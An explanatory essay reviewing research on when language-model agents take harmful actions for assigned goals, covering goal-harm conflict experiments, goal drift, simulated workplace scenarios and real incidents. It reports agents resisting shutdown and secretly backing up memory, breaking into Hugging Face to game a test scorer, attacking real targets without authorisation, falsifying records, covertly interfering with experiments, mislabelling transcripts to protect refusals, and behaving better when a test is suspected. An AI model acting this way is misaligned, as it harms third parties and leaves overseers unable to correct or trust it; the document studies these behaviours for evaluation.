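Developers and users often state a language-model agent's goal in its instructions, so an observer doesn't have to infer it. The observer still has to predict whether the agent will do something harmful when that is the only way to achieve the goal. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, call this situation a goal-harm conflict. They paired 14 goals with 18 harms to make 252 conflicts and tested the open-weight model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on them. The goals range from avoiding ten minutes offline to preventing 100 deaths, and the harms from delaying non-urgent help to leaving someone to die.

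### Importance and severity

Jaipersaud and Creager first scored goals and harms separately. They asked the language model which goal in every pair would be worse to lose, and which harm in every pair would be worse to do. They then fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the answers, which gave each goal an importance score and each harm a severity score. The scores matched the direction of 99% of the goal comparisons and 98% of the harm comparisons.

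The model then faced each conflict in a few lines of text and answered with a single letter. The difference *d* between its internal scores for the two letters is the logarithm of the odds that it picks the harmful option. When *d* is 0 the odds are even, when it is 2 the model picks harm 88% of the time, and when it is −2 it does so 12% of the time. Jaipersaud and Creager tested whether

$$d_{ij} \approx \alpha + \beta_G\, G_i - \beta_H\, H_j$$

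where G_i is the importance of goal *i*, H_j is the severity of harm *j*, and the other three symbols are constants fitted to the conflicts. Under this formula, a more important goal raises *d* by the same amount whatever the harm is. The noisy-choice model makes the same prediction for an agent with fixed trade-off weights.

They fitted the constants to some of the conflicts and predicted *d* for the rest. The table gives R², the share of the variation in *d* that a prediction accounts for.

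| Basis for the prediction | R² on held-out conflicts |
|---|---|
| Goal importance only | 0.234 |
| Harm severity only | 0.302 |
| Both | 0.558 |
| Both, with an adjustment for each category of harm | 0.590 |
| A separate effect for each goal and harm, fitted to the conflicts themselves | 0.810 |

Importance and severity together account for over half of the variation, although the comparisons used to measure them never set a goal against a harm. The prediction was almost as good (0.544) for a goal that the researchers left out of the fitting. An observer could therefore estimate how this model would treat a new goal by asking only how bad losing that goal would be.

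Judging by the last row of the table, most of the remaining variation seems to come from particular goals and harms affecting the model's choices in a conflict more or less than their scores imply. Adjusting for categories of harm such as deception or coercion helped very little. If the model had refused some category of harm whatever the stakes, this adjustment should have helped more.

### From an answer to an action

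In the next experiment, the model answered the same question and then had to call one of two simulated tools, one of which did the harm. In some runs, Jaipersaud and Creager wrote the answer into the conversation themselves. The model took the harmful action about 98% of the time after a harmful answer and about 3% of the time after a refusal, although the instructions allowed it to reconsider.

These two figures worked almost equally well for every conflict, so the probability of a harmful answer was very close to the probability of a harmful action. This link is much tighter than the one Zhou and Ackerman found between models' preferences and the quality of their writing. But many of the inserted answers were ones the model would hardly ever have given. If its own preference directly controlled the action, it should often have acted against those answers. It seems instead that the preference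 affects the first answer, and the model then sticks to whatever answer is in the conversation. An observer can rely on this link when an agent has just committed to a choice, but less so otherwise.

### The same conflict in different settings

Jaipersaud and Creager then wrote short fictional scenarios around 94 of the conflicts. When the model still answered with one letter, the added context lowered *d* by about 7.5 on average. A conflict with a *d* of 4 in the bare question would fall to about −3.1 in the scenario, reducing how often the model would choose harm from 98% to 4%. The ranking of the conflicts by *d* changed less, with a rank correlation of 0.69 between the two versions. The bare question is therefore reasonably good for identifying the riskiest conflicts, but its estimates of how often the model will do harm are very poor.

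The form of the response also affected how much harm the model did. It did more when it described its next action in a sentence, and more still when it had to issue a tool call. The researchers then put the same conflicts into a simulated mailbox where the model could take several steps. In the easiest version, the model could see all the messages and was told in a note that the harmful action was the only way to keep the goal. The next version left out the note, and in the last, every message also started unopened.

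The table shows the results for all 94 conflicts. The last column covers only one of them, in which the model could avoid ten minutes offline by giving confidential model weights to an outsider. When asked the bare question, it chose to give the outsider the weights with a probability of 84%.

| Setting | Ended in harm or refusal | Harmful share of those | Harmful overall | Harmful in the single conflict |
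|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario, one-letter answer | 100% | 38% | 38% | Under 0.1% |
| Scenario, one-sentence answer | 92% | 52% | 48% | 10 of 10 |
| Scenario, tool call | 87% | 85% | 74% | 10 of 10 |
| Mailbox, facts and harmful action stated | 77% | 59% | 45% | 10 of 20 |
| Mailbox, only the facts stated | 59% | 43% | 25% | 7 of 20 |
| Mailbox, nothing stated | 16% | 18% | 3% | 1 of 20 |

No single trade-off weight between the goal and the harm could produce the results in the last column. Both stayed the same, yet the model was almost certain to refuse when it had to answer with a single letter and caused harm in every response when it could answer in a sentence.

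### Why the lowest rate is not mostly refusal

The 3% rate of harm in the last row doesn't by itself show that the model is reluctant to do harm, because it refused in only about 13% of those runs. The other 84% ended in neither harm nor refusal. These include runs where the model took a harmless alternative or passed the decision to somebody else, and runs where it never found the conflict. In one, it listed the inbox, opened a single message that didn't mention the threat to its goal, and reported that nothing needed doing.

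A more thorough agent with the same priorities would find the conflict more often and might do much more harm. Similarly, a courier that never checks its gauge will rarely recharge first, but that is almost no evidence about *w*.

The harmful share also fell among the runs that ended in harm or refusal, from 59% to 18%. That fall is less certain, because it might not hold for other goals and harms, and 25 of the 94 conflicts had no such runs in the hardest version. It also depends on how a language model classified the runs, and one of the researchers agreed with the model's classification on only 25 of 30 runs.

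These figures all come from one model, which is much weaker than current ones. Another model could have quite different constants and rates, and importance and severity might not simply add up for it. The prompts for the mailbox and the two-tool experiment also told the model that everything was fictional, so its willingness to do harm there may not carry over to situations it takes to be real. The method is more general than the results, since any evaluator can report how often an agent reached a decision and, separately, what it decided.

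### Rankings of general values

Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, looked for broader priorities that might predict harmful behaviour across many situations. They wrote 3,000 dilemmas, called AIRiskDilemmas, and tagged the two actions in each with the values that support them, such as truthfulness or care. When a model picks an action, the values supporting it are counted as beating those supporting the other action. The researchers then used these results to rank 16 values with Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players.

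The rankings can help explain why models disagree. In one dilemma, an AI writing teacher told to grade only technique notices a student's hidden plea for help. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3, which rank care among their top three values, reported it. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which rank care tenth and eleventh, did not.

The priorities models stated differed from those they showed in their choices. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both ranked privacy 14th when asked to compare values directly, but first in their choices. The priorities also depended on who was affected. On average, models ranked justice about seven places higher when an action affected people than when it affected other AI systems.

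Chiu and colleagues report that actions tagged with truthfulness were much less likely to involve power-seeking or privacy violations, while those tagged with care were more likely to involve deception. This is weak evidence that values predict behaviour, because the value and the risk are both labels on the same chosen action. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) uses the same dilemmas but reports value rankings and the rate of risky choices separately.

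A better test used HarmBench, a separate benchmark of whether models assist with misuse such as cybercrime. Across 28 models, those that ranked privacy higher tended to be safer on HarmBench (a correlation of 0.51), and those that ranked care higher tended to be less safe (−0.48). Six of the 16 values had statistically significant correlations, compared with about one expected by chance. However, safety training could affect both the rankings and the HarmBench scores without the values causing the behaviour. Correlations of this size can help an evaluator choose which models to examine first, but they are of little use for predicting what a model will do in a particular conflict.

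Such rankings also depend on the test's format. According to Jaipersaud and Creager, *Generative Value Conflicts Reveal LLM Priorities*, by Liu and colleagues, shows that models' priorities shift between multiple-choice questions and open-ended responses. Qwen's choices changed similarly when it could answer in a sentence. The choice of conflicts may matter too. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) takes its 12 pairs of values from a psychological theory of which human values oppose each other, whereas Chiu and colleagues started from questions about AI safety.

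### Drift over long tasks

An agent may follow its assigned goal at first and later stop, which researchers call goal drift. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four models manage a simulated share portfolio. The instructions set a goal, such as minimising carbon emissions, while colleagues and investors sent messages pushing for a competing one, such as profit. The drift score is how much the share of the budget invested in line with the assigned goal falls under this pressure. A fall from 80% without pressure to 60% with it gives a score of 0.2.

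When the instructions simply set profit as the goal, the scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. Telling the models to ignore everything except the assigned goal nearly eliminated the drift. But it returned when the instructions told the agents to pursue profit for a while, as a step towards lower emissions, and then switch back. The longer the first phase lasted, the more the agents drifted.

The drift could mean that these agents had come to want profit for its own sake, or that they were continuing a pattern from their earlier actions. When Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase of the conversation with meaningless text of the same length, most of the drift disappeared, so the conversation's length was not enough to explain it. When they replaced the agent's earlier responses with random strings, drift rose with the number of strings. Those strings contained no sign of a desire for profit,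 so this result favours the pattern explanation, though Arike and colleagues call it only suggestive.

Newer models resist direct pressure much better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) found almost no drift over 30 steps in any model tested except the older GPT-4o-mini. The researchers then had the newer models take over from a GPT-4o-mini agent that had already drifted. Several continued the drift, and only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered across these experiments. A model's record under direct pressure was therefore a poor guide to whether it would continue another agent's drift. A direct test of obedience didn't predict this well either. Qwen3-235B was among the best at following the system's instructions over a user's conflicting ones, but it readily took on the older model's drift.

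An agent can also abandon its assigned goal to avoid harm. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents instructions that favoured one value over another, such as speed over security, and put comments in the code that argued for the opposite. GPT-5 mini increasingly broke the instruction to favour speed, and by the ninth of 12 tasks it did so in every run. When the instruction favoured security and the comments argued for speed, it hardly ever broke the instruction. Grok Code Fast 1, by contrast, dropped an instruction to protect privacy when comments argued for more useful data.

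This asymmetry suggests that GPT-5 mini gives security more weight than speed. But some of the comments were presented as coming from security reviewers or auditors, so they could also have changed the model's beliefs about what its employer wanted. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by having the employer see the comments and confirm the original instruction. A model whose only goal is to do what its employer wants should then go back to favouring speed.

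### Rates from simulated workplaces

In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several companies would sometimes blackmail a fictional engineer or executive to avoid being shut down or replaced. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) describes newer failures in simulated workplaces. In one scenario, managers have overruled an agent that objected to an AI experiment on ethical grounds. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid this in 11 of them. Ten of the other 11 models never interfered covertly, although most sometimes interfered openly.

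In a different scenario, a company founder asks for help that would conceal a suspicious payment from investors. DeepSeek V4 altered company records in all 20 runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. GPT-5.5 altered them in 13 runs, but in some runs it refused to help or warned the investors against the founder's wishes. Someone who described GPT-5.5 as loyal to its user would have been wrong about the runs where it refused or warned the investors, and someone who described it as determined to stop fraud would have been wrong about the 13 where it altered records.

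The rates are also uncertain because with 13 out of 20 runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 82%. Lynch and colleagues warn against using the rates to rank models, because they developed the scenarios by looking for failures in particular models. A model with a low rate might fail as often as the others in scenarios developed for it.

### Telling a motive from a mistake

Lynch and colleagues also asked models to judge whether another AI had followed its operator's instructions. In all 18 transcripts, the AI had refused on ethical grounds, so the right label was "non-compliant". The researchers told the judges that transcripts with this label would be used to train future models not to behave this way. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 86% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.8 74%.

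The models may have made these errors because they misunderstood the question, or to protect the refusals. To test this, the researchers kept the transcripts the same but said that "compliant" labels would be used to discourage behaviour instead. Errors fell to 17% for Mythos Preview and 3% for Opus 4.8. A misunderstanding would have produced the same errors in both versions, so the expected consequence must have influenced the labels. Højmark and colleagues used the same kind of test to find out whether models were pursuing a grader's approval.

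Misunderstanding still contributed to the errors. Mythos Preview mislabelled 28% of the transcripts when no consequence was stated. Even when the correct label would discourage refusals, a stricter definition of compliance cut its errors from 86% to 7%, but the model then gave no valid label in 76% of cases, usually because it refused. When Lynch and colleagues kept the original definition and added an option to decline, Mythos Preview mislabelled 4% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 mislabelled 27%.

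A judge with the goal of protecting refusals could give a false label, refuse to answer or use the option to decline, and the wording of the task affected which it did. Knowing the goal is therefore not enough to predict the judge's answer. Models from other companies made far fewer errors, but the transcripts involved refusals that Claude models may be especially likely to defend.

### Resisting shutdown

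Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risks, reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 and some other models sometimes disabled a script that would have shut them down before they finished a set of maths problems. The models also had instructions to finish the problems, so they might have treated the shutdown as an obstacle to the task, though some people saw their behaviour as self-preservation.

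Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind tested whether ambiguous instructions caused the resistance by making it clear that allowing the shutdown took priority over the problems. The models then stopped resisting. A model that cared strongly about its own survival should have kept resisting at least some of the time, so this is good evidence that ambiguity caused the behaviour in those models. It doesn't show that the same is true of other models, and Palisade later found that some models sometimes interfered with shutdown even when explicitly instructed not to.

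One of Lynch and colleagues' simulations is also harder to explain by ambiguity. Gemini 3.1 Pro had instructions to accept a shutdown gracefully, but it backed up its memory, and when the operator objected, it secretly made another backup. Its goal might still have been to continue its work rather than to survive for its own sake. Researchers could test this by shutting an agent down both when it has work left and when it has none. If it resisted only while work remained, self-preservation would be a poor explanation.

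### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI initially reported that the agents did this to steal the test's solutions, according to The Decoder. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. They concluded instead that the agents' main goal was to understand how the test's scorer worked, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

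Either motive could explain the break-in. But Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, says that the agents found a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours, then worked together for days to make the scorer accept their cheats. Agents that wanted only the solutions would have had little reason to spend those days on the scorer.

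The agents' own accounts can't establish their motive, since noze reports that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. A replay that gave one group of agents the scorer's code and another the solutions could provide stronger evidence. If METR is right about the motive, the first group should commit fewer break-ins. There may also be no single motive, because about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents on the shared message board joined the attack.

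### Knowing that a target is real

UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, had a similar incident when it ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them.

The model might have believed that its targets were simulated, or it might have known they were real and given little weight to the harm. A courier might likewise drive past the charger because its gauge is stuck or because its *w* is low. Anthropic found signs of both problems in Claude when it reviewed related incidents. Claude tended to dismiss evidence that it was on the real internet, and it was willing to take harmful actions to complete a task.

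Researchers could help separate these explanations by replaying the challenge and telling the model that its target was a real and unrelated person. If it then attacked less often, a mistaken belief probably contributed to the original attacks. Otherwise, the model probably gave little weight to the harm.

However, the model might not believe what it was told. Descriptions of its internal activity, like those that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues produced, could help show whether it did. If the model still treated the target as simulated, the replay would not have tested how much weight the model gives to real harm.

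A drop in attacks would also be hard to interpret if the model suspected that the replay was a test. Anthropic's 2025 study of agentic misalignment found that Claude misbehaved less when it said it was in a test than when it said the situation was real. That is only a correlation, but Lynch and colleagues cite an experiment in which suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of recognising a test raised its rate of blackmail in the original scenario from 0% to about 7%. Suppressing these signs during a replay would help show whether a model held back because of the harm or because it suspected a test.
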